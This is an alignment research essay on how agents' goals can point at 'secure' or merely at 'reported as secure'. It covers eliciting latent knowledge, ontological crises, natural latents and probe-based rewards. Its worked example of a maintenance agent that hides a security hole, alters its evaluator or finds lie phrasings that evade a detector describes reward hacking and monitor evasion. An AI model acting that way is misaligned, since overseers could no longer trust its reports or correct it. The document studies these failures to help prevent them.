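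Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't provide this link. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, which the person will probably overlook unless the pictures include news coverage of mass graves. The AI may learn that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. The maintenance agent could similarly learn that the company dislikes reports of break-ins.

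People could instead rank the AI's actions, but they can't predict all the effects, and some actions may not fit their models of the world at all. For example, a person in a premodern society had no concept of genetic engineering. Observing people's behaviour also gives incomplete information about their values, because behaviour depends on their estimates and doesn't show how they value things their choices can't affect.

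Wentworth thinks that at least some concepts correspond to something in the world. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree reveals something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model could recognize that pattern. For such concepts, the problem is to find the right variables in the agent's model.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

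Developers could try to train the agent to report what its model contains. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to make such reports honest. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people judge which predictions look good. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictions for those actions would look just as good. But to predict the picture correctly, the AI's model must somehow represent the tampering.

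Suppose the maintenance agent's world model predicts clean logs after a patch. The patch may close the hole, or it may stop the service from recording break-ins. The developers add a "reporter", a component that reads the world model's internal state and answers questions such as "Can attackers read the records?" They train it on patches for which the engineer is sure of the answer.

At least two reporters would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" finds the variables that represent the hole and converts their values into the engineer's terms. The "human simulator" works out what the engineer would conclude from the predicted logs and gives that answer.

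| What the patch does | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the hole | Secure | Secure |
| Leaves the hole open, with break-ins visible in the logs | Insecure | Insecure |
| Hides break-ins in a way the engineer would notice | Insecure | Insecure |
| Hides break-ins in a way she would not notice | Insecure | Secure |

The training data cover only the first three rows. If the planner uses the reporter's answer as its utility function, the human simulator rewards the planner for finding patches of the kind in the last row.

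Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A solution would therefore leave open what to do about ghosts, or about concepts such as consciousness that people don't fully understand.

### What a more accurate evaluator adds

As with the two value functions that fit the same rewards, the evaluator's mistakes favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them. If the labels are perfect, both reporters fit them equally well. This is because the evaluator labels outcomes and not the variables in the agent's model.

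A better evaluator can at least label harder cases, which can rule out a reporter that simulates a weaker evaluator. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person plan an attack and label the result while another only observes. Suppose the software has 100 possible weaknesses and the planner uses number 9. The observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, so they find nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, also gets it right.

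AI assistants could teach the engineer about attacks that nobody currently understands, and she could then label those too. The training data would then rule out a simulator of the unaided engineer, but not a simulator of the engineer working with her assistants. She may also never understand as much as the agent does. Christiano and colleagues think that training could find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them to a person.

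People could go further and adopt whatever world model predicts best. That would close the gap in knowledge, but they might not recognize anything in the new model as a security hole or an attacker. They could then label the logs but not label the service as secure or insecure.

The tie is dangerous when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but a later plan can deceive or alter it. If the evaluator judged correctly in every situation the planner could bring about, a simulator of it would also always be right.

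*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general result about such cases. In one of its examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so developers can check its answers about temperature but not about whether the sun was shining. An AI may know more than its developers even when both receive the same data. For example, a drone's model may infer the shapes of nearby objects from laser readings that the drone's operator can't interpret.

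The theorem concerns agents that choose an optimal policy after any change in their environment. Feedback that depends only on behaviour can't guarantee that training produces an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce an agent that simulates the evaluation. The theorem doesn't show that simulators are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that favour some agents based on their internal workings.

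### Penalties meant to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues tried to favor the direct translator by penalizing features of the reporter's internal computation. One idea was to penalize complexity, because a simulator needs a complete model of how the engineer thinks, while a translator only needs a description of how her concepts appear in the agent's model. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe. For a small world model, the translator might take 1 million, so the penalty would favor the translator. For a larger model whose variables are further from the engineer's concepts, the translator might take 50 million, and the penalty would favor the simulator.

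Penalizing computation time seemed more promising. The translator can reuse what the world model has already computed about what is happening, whereas the simulator has to reconstruct the engineer's reasoning to answer even one question. The penalty fails if reproducing her reasoning takes little computation on all the training questions, but Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

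They also considered penalizing reporters that depend on late stages of the world model's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the model predicts a theft, while the simulator also needs the predicted logs. But if an attacker disables the logging first and steals the records later, the model implies that the engineer will see nothing before it has determined whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what the engineer will believe would then answer "secure" before the translator could answer, and so would incur a smaller penalty.

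Another approach compares answers across cases. If two patches have almost the same effects but only one hides its break-ins successfully, a simulator will call that one secure and the other insecure. People could penalize such suspicious differences. To avoid the penalty, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across many cases, which might take more computation than honesty. Christiano and colleagues suspected that it could still find a way.

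In judging these ideas, they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible case of failure. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method meeting this standard exists. A penalty that fails in some imaginable cases could still help in practice, and their best guess at a practical method would use many of these ideas.

Christiano and colleagues thought a full solution might be enough for outer alignment, because people could use the honest answers to score predicted futures. An agent trained on those scores might still behave well in training but badly afterwards. They expected the same techniques to help with this inner alignment problem, because developers again need to favor an honest policy over a dishonest one that scores equally well.

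### When the agent rebuilds its world model

Suppose the developers do find the variable for "secure" and define the utility function $u$ on it. The agent keeps learning, and its next world model may not contain that variable. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis and gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent's model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model.

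Designers could prevent this by defining the goal on the agent's observations, which stay the same when the model changes, but that would bring back the delusion box. They could also stop the agent from changing its model, at the cost of a much less capable agent. De Blanc instead proposed translating the utility function. Let $\phi(s \mid s')$ be the probability that state $s'$ in the new model corresponds to state $s$ in the old one. The new utility is then

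$$u_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, u_{\text{old}}(s).$$

He chose $\phi$ together with a second map, $\psi$, from the old model back to the new one, so that each model could reproduce the other's predictions. If $T^x$ gives the effect of action $x$, then

$$\psi\, T^x_{\text{old}}\, \phi \approx T^x_{\text{new}} \quad \text{for every action } x.$$

If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same state that the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

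De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. His program found this correspondence:

| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
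| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect. A goal in the middle of the corridor would have been harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand at old location 3, the translated utility would be 1 at new location 4 and about 0.5 at new location 3. This suits designers who meant "one step from the right end". But old location 3 was also two steps from the left end, and designers who meant that would want the agent at new location 3. Both descriptions fit the same location in the old model, so the designers had no reason to say which they meant.

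De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, his program found several different solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs.

Matching the effects of every action across two world models could still help distinguish "secure" from "reported as secure" when labels do not. Altering the evaluator's report changes the verdict but leaves the security hole open, so an accurate model predicts different effects on the two variables even if the agent never takes that action. If both models represent these effects, a translation that preserves them should not map one variable to the other. This would protect a pointer to the goal that the developers had already found, but they would still need another way to find it.

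Another option is to infer the goal again each time the model improves. *Finding Goals in the World Model* takes this approach and expects a better world model to give a better estimate of what the operator wants. It also warns that the method's preference for simple utility functions could produce strange results if the agent's concepts differ greatly from people's. Suppose the goals "the service is secure" and "the report says it is secure" explain the operator's behaviour equally well. If the new model needs 45 bits to express the first goal and 15 bits to express the second, the method assigns the second a probability $2^{30}$ (about a billion) times as high.

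### Concepts that different models should share

Some concepts should carry over from one model to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent can be sure that a second agent's model contains the information in one of the first agent's latent variables. They assume that the two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The agents may use different latent variables, but once either agent's latent is known, learning about one part must reveal nothing more about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition "mediation".

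Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. She has that guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies "redundancy", meaning that either part alone is enough to work out the latent's value. A latent that meets both conditions is a "natural latent".

The proof relies on the two parts being connected only through Bob's latent. If Alice can work out her latent from each part alone, the parts share that information, so Bob's latent must contain it. This redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if she can work it out from each part alone.

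Temperature is one of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large region is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, measuring one region gives almost no further information about the others. This partly answers de Blanc's worry about the agent with a quantum model. If the new model predicts the same behaviour for separate regions of the gas and explains what connects them, it must still contain the temperature in some form, even if it has no variable for atoms.

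Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows for error. Entropy, $H$, measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and Alice's satisfies redundancy to within $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{Bob}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}} .$$

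In their worked example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, finds the median result, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

The guarantee is weakest for flaws that are hard to detect. Suppose half of all versions of the company's software contain a certain hole, and two separate groups of servers run the same version. If tests on either group are right 99% of the time, they leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the hole. Assuming exact mediation, any suitable model leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether the hole exists. If the tests are right only 75% of the time, they leave 0.81 bits, and the bound for the model rises to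 1.62 bits. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can't exceed one bit, so this bound guarantees nothing.

The theorem has other limits. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The engineer and the agent may also disagree about the relevant predictions, which is likely when the agent knows more. Even when the agent's model contains the information, it may be very hard to extract.

Most importantly for the pointer, the evaluator's verdict can be a natural latent too. If the same verdict appears on a dashboard and in an email, it can be read from either copy, and it explains why the two agree. The theorem's guarantee would then cover "reported as secure" as well as "secure". Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

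They think models share many concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize. Christiano and colleagues were less confident in 2021. They saw some recognizable structure inside language models but also much that nobody could explain, and thought models might become harder to understand as their abilities surpassed people's.

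### Training on a model's internal representations

Researchers can look for these concepts with a probe, a small model that predicts a property from another network's internal activity. Harris and colleagues review earlier evidence that researchers can use this activity to tell whether a statement is true, even when the text is misleading, and can find some of this information without labels. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which simple probes predicted whether a model's next answer would be correct.

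In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train a language model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to make fewer false claims. They started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers then trained one probe to locate claims in the text and another to estimate whether each claim was false.

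When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had fixed the problem. The reward multiplied this estimate by scores for legibility and relevance, since the probes would not necessarily detect an unreadable or irrelevant reply. Scoring a response this way was about 90 times cheaper than the original checking procedure.

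With the probes running and the best of 32 attempts selected for each correction, the trained model was 58% less likely to make false claims than the original. Most of the reduction came from the corrections. Inserting them while the model was still writing improved what it wrote next, which contributed 35 percentage points, and the errors they fixed directly contributed another 13. The remaining 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 31% without any training on the reward.

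The probes stayed useful under this training, but the design protected them by having them read, during training, the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. The new model could learn to write text that misled the frozen copy, but it couldn't change how that copy represented false claims. The reward was therefore still behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, since it depended only on what the new model wrote.

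Prasad and colleagues also used the probes on the trained model's own activity to choose among its attempts. Removing this selection made the results slightly worse, which suggests the activity remained informative. But training had never rewarded the model for changing that activity, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training did.

The probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so they could have learned to detect what Gemini would accept instead of what is true. Prasad and colleagues argue that small probes reading existing concepts have fewer ways to fit the labels than a large reward model. This should reduce the number of wrong answers, but it doesn't help if the evaluator's likely verdict is one of the concepts the model represents.

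There is some evidence that models represent something like the probability that a verifier will accept their answer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that a small probe can predict a model's expected reward from an automatic verifier on a given problem, using the model's internal activity and its uncertainty about each word. The training algorithm subtracts this prediction from the actual reward as a baseline, so if an answer earns 1 and the probe predicted 0.7, the algorithm reinforces the answer with a weight of 0.3. The verifier still provides the reward, so a bad probe mainly makes learning less efficient. A developer looking for a representation of "the patch is secure" in such a model might instead find one of "the verifier will probably accept this".

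A model has more incentive to evade a detector that directly affects its reward. Training with a lie detector can lead to either honesty or evasion, as the title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates. The paper also closely examines one example, in which the detector's readings depended heavily on whether a response was true, even for responses quite unlike its training data. But irrelevant features also affected the readings, and the researchers could write a sensible response by hand that exploited this.

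Suppose the maintenance agent earns 0.3 for admitting that a patch leaves a hole, 1 for lying that the patch is secure without being caught, and 0 for lying and being caught. If the detector catches 90% of lies, lying earns 0.1 on average, so training favors honesty. But if the agent finds a phrasing of the lie that the detector catches only half the time, lying earns 0.5 on average, and training reinforces that phrasing. If a person can find such a phrasing by hand, long training could probably find it too.

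Training may also change how the agent represents a lie, which could weaken a detector that reads the agent's current activity instead of a frozen copy's. Byrnes's agent may be less vulnerable to this than a language model trained as a whole, because a reward for seeming honest would adjust its value function and not directly change how its world model represents a hole. The agent could still affect its world model indirectly by choosing which observations it receives.

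## The designs compared on one planning agent

Even with a good pointer, designers have to decide what the planner consults when it compares plans. Suppose the maintenance agent finds a hole in the service and its planner comes up with three plans: fix the hole, hide it from the evaluator, or alter the evaluator to always report "secure".

The fix works with probability 0.7, and any evaluator notices when it fails. A hidden hole gets past the engineer 80% of the time, but past a more accurate evaluator only 1% of the time. Altering the evaluator always produces a good report and leaves the hole open.

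### Which plan wins

The first design uses a value function that learns from the engineer's scores. As before, it divides its weight between "the service is secure" and "the evaluator reports that it is secure". The engineer's mistakes gradually move all the weight to the second, so fixing the hole is worth 0.7, hiding it 0.8 and altering the evaluator 1. The agent alters the evaluator if it knows how, and otherwise hides the hole. Hiding the hole is an outer failure because the engineer rewarded it. Altering the evaluator is harder to classify. The engineer never rewarded it in training, which suggests an inner failure, but the altered evaluator would return exactly the reward the agent expected.

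If the more accurate evaluator provides the scores and training leaves the weight evenly divided, hiding the hole is worth only 0.005 and altering the evaluator 0.5, so the agent fixes the hole. Altering the evaluator becomes the agent's best option only if more than 0.7 of the weight is on the report, which could still happen if the evaluator's rare mistakes add up over a long run. "Outer" and "inner" still mean the same things, but nearly all the remaining risk is inner.

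The designers could also remove the value function and have the accurate evaluator score each outcome the planner predicts. Altering the evaluator then scores about 0, because the present evaluator scores the predicted outcome, in which the hole stays open. It would score 1 if the planner instead used its prediction of what the altered evaluator would report.

Hiding the hole scores 0.01 on average under this design, but a planner that generates 300 independent ways of hiding it has about a 95% chance of finding one that passes ($1 - 0.99^{300}$). That version scores 1, higher than the fix. This is an outer alignment failure. Inner alignment in Byrnes's sense no longer applies, because the agent has no learned values that could differ from the evaluator's.

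A utility function on the world model gives the fix 0.7 and the other plans 0, provided it refers to the right variable. If it refers to "reported as secure" instead, the plan to alter the evaluator wins with a score of 1. This resembles an outer failure, since the formula doesn't express what the designers want. But the designers may have chosen the right concept and attached it to the wrong variable, a mistake that neither "outer" nor "inner" describes well.

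### A reward that also reads the agent's internals

The last design uses the engineer's scores again and adds a monitor that reads the agent's internal activity while it plans. The reward function subtracts 1 whenever the monitor reports that the agent means to hide a hole or alter the evaluator. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of such plans and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The fix then averages 0.65, compared with 0.1 for altering the evaluator and −0.1 for hiding the hole. Altering the evaluator would beat the fix only if the monitor caught fewer than 35% of those plans, and hiding the hole only if it caught fewer than 15%.

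Byrnes thinks human social and moral drives depend on rewards of this kind, and he uses fear of spiders to explain their advantage. A genome can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but it can't directly detect that a person has reason to believe one is nearby. If only the sight were punished, people would learn to close their eyes. They stay afraid with their eyes closed because the reward also responds to what they believe. Similarly, an evaluator that penalizes only visible holes teaches the agent to hide them. A reward that responds to the agent's belief that a hole exists keeps penalizing the agent even after it hides the hole.

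The agent can also receive the penalty while it is still considering the plan. This matters for irreversible actions, because the value function can learn to reject them before the agent ever takes one.

Such a reward is only partly independent of the agent, and it is wrong if the agent's beliefs are wrong. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives the example of someone thinking about eating a salty cracker. The person's world model predicts that the plan will provide salt, while the body directly signals that it needs salt. Byrnes expects feedback from people to be rare and expensive, and suggests this mixture as a compromise between relying on that feedback alone and relying on a fully learned reward.

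The monitor has to recognize bad reasons, and nobody has a reliable method for that yet. An optional part of the Alignment Research Center's research program is a tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". If the whole program works, developers could flag deception inside a model and train against the flags. The experiments with lie detectors suggest that this training could also teach a model to evade detection.

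Outer and inner alignment overlap under this design because the reward function scores the agent's reasons. Doing the right thing for the wrong reasons is usually the standard inner failure. Here, if the monitor misses a bad reason, the score is wrong, which is an outer failure, and training on that score gives the agent a bad goal, which is an inner failure.

| Design | Fix | Hide | Alter | What lets a bad plan win | Are "outer" and "inner" distinct? |
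|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function trained on the engineer's scores | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | The engineer approves hidden holes | Mostly, but altering fits neither well |
| Value function trained on a more accurate evaluator | 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.5 | More than 0.7 of the weight is on the report | Yes, and most of the risk is inner |
| Evaluator judges every imagined outcome | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0 | The search finds an outcome that the evaluator misjudges | Only "outer" applies |
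| Utility function on the world model | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | The function refers to the wrong variable or overrates a state | Only "outer" applies, and a bad pointer strains it |
| Reward that also reads internals | 0.65 | −0.1 | 0.1 | The monitor misses most bad plans of one kind | They overlap |

On these numbers, having the evaluator judge every imagined outcome looks about as good as using the utility function, and it doesn't require anyone to find a variable. But it takes far more compute than the other designs.

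### Why the learned value function comes back

If the planner generates 10,000 plans and the evaluator needs a minute for each, one decision takes about 167 hours, or a week. A repair that involves 100 decisions would take almost two years. The designers could cut each decision to ten minutes by running 1,000 copies of the evaluator at once, but each decision would still use a total of 167 hours of evaluator time.

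When the evaluator only provides rewards, it judges only the one plan out of 10,000 that the agent carries out, which takes a minute per decision. A value function that takes a millisecond per plan can compare all 10,000 in ten seconds. Designers who begin with a slow, accurate evaluator therefore have a strong reason to train a fast approximation of it, but the approximation can be wrong about unusual plans.

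One compromise is to let the value function choose the ten most promising plans and have the evaluator check only those. A bad plan then has to be rated highly by the value function and approved by the evaluator. This is weaker than two independent checks, because a value function that learned from the evaluator will rate highly the plans that the evaluator mistakenly approves. The value function may also leave every good plan out of the ten.

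*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* adds another reason by assuming that the agent can't run hypothetical plans through the real reward function, and can learn about that function only by seeing what it returns.

Planning far ahead creates a further need for a learned estimate. An agent can imagine only so many steps, and the last imagined state may be good or bad because of what comes next. One of Byrnes's commenters gave the example of an agent that earns reward for being high up. The top of a slide earns a high reward but has a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Planners therefore commonly add up the predicted rewards $\hat r$ for $H$ imagined steps and then add a learned value for the state they reach:

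$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r_t + \gamma^H\, V(z_H).$$

If every step earns the same reward, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the planner looks three steps ahead, the predicted rewards make up about 3% of the score ($1 - 0.99^3$) and the learned value makes up the other 97%.

### How current systems plan

MuZero set the pattern of learning to predict both rewards and values. According to Byrnes, predicting both helps an agent interpret a sudden drop in predicted value between two imagined steps. Without a reward prediction, the agent can't tell whether its estimates are inconsistent or it has just collected a reward.

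*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that uses its world model mainly for practice. Its developers train the world model on video, add a learned reward predictor, and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning on sequences the world model generates. A value head estimates the rewards that would come after each sequence ends. This stage doesn't use the real reward function, so the policy learns whatever the reward predictor has learned, including its mistakes.

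TD-MPC2, a system for robot control, plans every time it acts. According to *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026), its default planner samples 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, keeping the best 64 each time and sampling the next round near them. It therefore evaluates 3,072 imagined sequences for one decision, each only three steps long. If each evaluation took a minute, one decision would take about 51 hours. According to *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), planners in the TD-MPC family estimate the value at the end of each sequence by averaging two learned critics chosen at random from a group.

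Joint-embedding planners come closest to using a utility function on the world model. These systems learn to predict a compressed representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. The robot version of *V-JEPA 2* (2025) converts a picture of the desired result into this kind of representation, then searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to it. It needs neither a reward nor a value function.

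However, the goal in such a system is the representation of a picture. If two situations look the same to the camera, they get the same representation, so the robot could do equally well by producing something that only looks like the desired result. The design therefore allows the maintenance agent's second plan, which is to hide the flaw. Many of these planners also ignore what happens on the way to the goal. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), a plan covers 25 steps but the planner scores only the last predicted state, so damage along the way doesn't affect the score unless it shows at the end.

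Some computer-use agents have an evaluator judge every imagined outcome. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested a version of one such agent, WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts and scores the result of each candidate action. The agent compares only three candidates at a time. Saving money on evaluation can introduce errors. The original length limit cut off 10% to 16% of the evaluator's answers before it had given a verdict, and those counted as scores of 0.

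### What happens without a learned value

Joint-embedding planners allow a direct test of whether the value function is needed. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, ran the same planners with two scoring rules. One rule measured the distance between the predicted state and the goal in the world model's representation. The other used a value function that had learned to estimate how many steps remained. These are the success rates for a standard planner that imagined 9,000 sequences per decision, using one of their two world models:

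| Task | Distance to goal | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a place in one of two rooms, 25 steps away | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Same, 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| Move a cube with a robot arm, 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Same, 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% |
| Bring a two-jointed arm into position, loose tolerance | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| Same, strict tolerance | 80.3% | 63.3% |

The learned value helped most in the two rooms, where a spot just behind the wall looks close but requires a detour through the door. For the arm, distance was already a good guide, and the learned value made results worse. The cube results look better than they are, since doing nothing succeeded 56.0% of the time at 25 steps and 45.3% at 100. With the other world model, the learned value didn't help on the longer walk either (49.3%, compared with 52.0% for distance).

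Sommer and Schilling also prove that accurate prediction doesn't make distance in the model's representation a good measure of progress toward a goal. Suppose one goal lies 1 unit away along the representation's first axis, and another lies 2 units away along the second. If we multiply every first coordinate by 10 and adjust the predictor to match, the model predicts exactly as well as before, but the first goal is now 10 units away and the second is still 2. Training on prediction alone doesn't connect distance to progress, so the designers have to add that connection. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) describes the same gap between predicting the next state and ranking futures by how close they bring the agent to its goal.

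One remedy is to build the value into the world model. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the representation so that distances in it approximate a learned value function. Planning improved, but the planner's goal again depended on the accuracy of a learned value function. According to the paper, the training method is also biased in random environments.

A world model can also form inside the value function. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent built without a world model. They changed one detail of a game state at a time and recorded the effect on the value function's estimate. They concluded that after long training the value function contained an implicit model of the game. An engineer may therefore be unable to correct such an agent's values without affecting its beliefs.

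Sommer and Schilling also trained a planner that needs 9 imagined sequences per decision and usually did better than the one that used 9,000. At a minute per evaluation, that would cut the time per decision from 150 hours to 9 minutes. This is the best reason to think a slow evaluator might one day judge every imagined outcome. But the planner learned to improve plans from a value function and still uses that function's estimates and gradients at every step, so a person or program that returns only a verdict couldn't replace that function.

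### Planners that exploit a wrong world model

Under any of the five designs, the planner can choose a bad plan if the world model predicts its results wrongly. Sommer and Schilling found a clear case among their planner's failures with the cube. The gripper missed the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Better search couldn't fix this, so they retrained the world model on the failures and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other. They don't know when the problem will recur. The remedy also requires the robot to fail first, so it doesn't help with irreversible mistakes.

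Predictable errors seem to be worse than random ones. *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* stored TD-MPC2's world model at low numerical precision, either with fixed rounding or with some randomness added. In most of the cases compared, fixed rounding gave more accurate one-step predictions but hurt the agent's performance more. The study also measures whether the planner drifts towards plans that the error makes look better. A fixed error gives the search a consistent direction to follow because, unlike a random one, it doesn't change each time. An evaluator whose mistakes an agent can predict also gives it a consistent direction to follow.

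Designers can make the planner more cautious. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) warns that a planner can exploit errors in the world model or the value function, and uses several world models and deliberately pessimistic estimates. *Beyond Policy Alignment* lowers a plan's score when the critics disagree about its final state. Neither method helps if all the models or critics make the same mistake.

Not every planner noticeably exploits its model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task in which an agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. The comparison covered one task with 30 test episodes, and models of other environments may be less accurate, according to the paper.

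Theory also supports planning fewer steps ahead. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) finds that the loss from planning over $T$ steps is about $T$ times the loss from planning over one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a world model reverses the order of two policies, so that the agent prefers the worse one. If the agent can choose among all small variations of a policy, some pair is always reversed unless the model ranks every policy correctly or rates them all the same.

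Such a reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a large one becomes possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, and $\varepsilon$ the largest reversal the designers will tolerate. The longest safe horizon is

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

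where the horizon means $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the designers will tolerate a reversal worth one step's full reward ($\varepsilon = 1$), a model with an error of 1% is safe for 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends this to 101 steps, so a model has to become a hundred times more accurate for the agent to plan about ten times further ahead. Planners can get around this by imagining fewer steps, but they then depend more on the learned value of whatever comes afterwards.

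The paper also proves that for every reversal a wrong world model causes, some wrong reward function would cause the same reversal in the real environment. So someone who sees only that the maintenance agent preferred a useless patch can't tell whether it had the wrong goal, or had the right goal but its world model wrongly predicted that the patch would work.

### Why anyone would keep the reward function

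Byrnes objected to training on a perfect reward. In a discussion about designing reward functions, a commenter recommended some mathematically defined goals, including one for an AI that lets people shut it down. Byrnes replied that a description of what an agent should want is different from a reward function. He argued that if designers had the right motivation in executable code, they would have no reason to keep the reward function. They could delete the reinforcement learning and put the motivation straight into the planner.

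The code might be correct but too slow to run on every imagined plan, in which case training a faster value function is worth the risk. More importantly, an evaluator can judge results perfectly without giving a planner a usable goal, because the evaluator's inputs are not the agent's latent variables. Byrnes notes that mathematical proposals usually don't say which variables in a learned world model represent a person or an off switch.

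Byrnes sees the reward function as a way to automatically edit a utility function that nobody can write down. He calls this arrangement "just awful" in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, but he studies it because developers may not find another way to give goals to an agent whose world model consists of many unlabeled variables.

So his question is a good objection to anyone who claims to have the goal in a form the planner can use, but a much weaker one to someone who has only an excellent evaluator.

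### Goals stored as beliefs

Towards_Keeperhood suggested that a capable agent might move its goals into its world model without being designed to. An agent that asks itself "what are my goals here?" before planning will often find a better plan, so its value function learns to favor asking. The world model supplies the answer and also predicts how well each plan would serve those goals. If those predictions prove more reliable than the value function's own estimates, the value function may learn to adopt them. The agent would then pursue whatever its world model contains under "my goals".

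Towards_Keeperhood thought this was more likely in very capable agents, because a simple value function isn't coherent enough for hard, long-range problems. For example, people don't feel that saving 1,000 lives is 1,000 times as good as saving one, but they can believe it and plan accordingly.

Byrnes disagreed about which part must handle a plan's complexity. In his view, the world model predicts what will happen, and the value function only rates how attractive the results are. Suppose someone considers picking the lock on a cabinet to get at the candy inside. If the world model predicts that the plan will succeed, the concept "me eating candy" becomes strongly active. The value function only needs to put a positive weight on that concept, so it can favor clever long-range plans without modeling how they work.

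He also denied that an agent could come to pursue an arbitrary goal just because it had labelled the goal as its own. If he declared that his utility was the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, the idea of raising it wouldn't motivate him, because nothing has ever connected it with reward. If a concept stops leading to reward, its weight falls. For example, a depressed person who puts on her favorite jazz and doesn't enjoy it will soon stop trying. Towards_Keeperhood accepted that rewards would erode a general liking for productive thinking that had nothing to do with results, but still thought that the world model's estimates did most of the long-range optimization.

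Suppose the maintenance agent's value function puts all its weight on "this plan serves my goals". The agent fixes the hole if it believes its job is to keep the service secure, but alters the evaluator if it believes its job is to produce good reports, even though its value function is the same in both cases. Towards_Keeperhood granted that one could still call this value function misaligned, but found it odd to blame the part that does so little of the optimizing.

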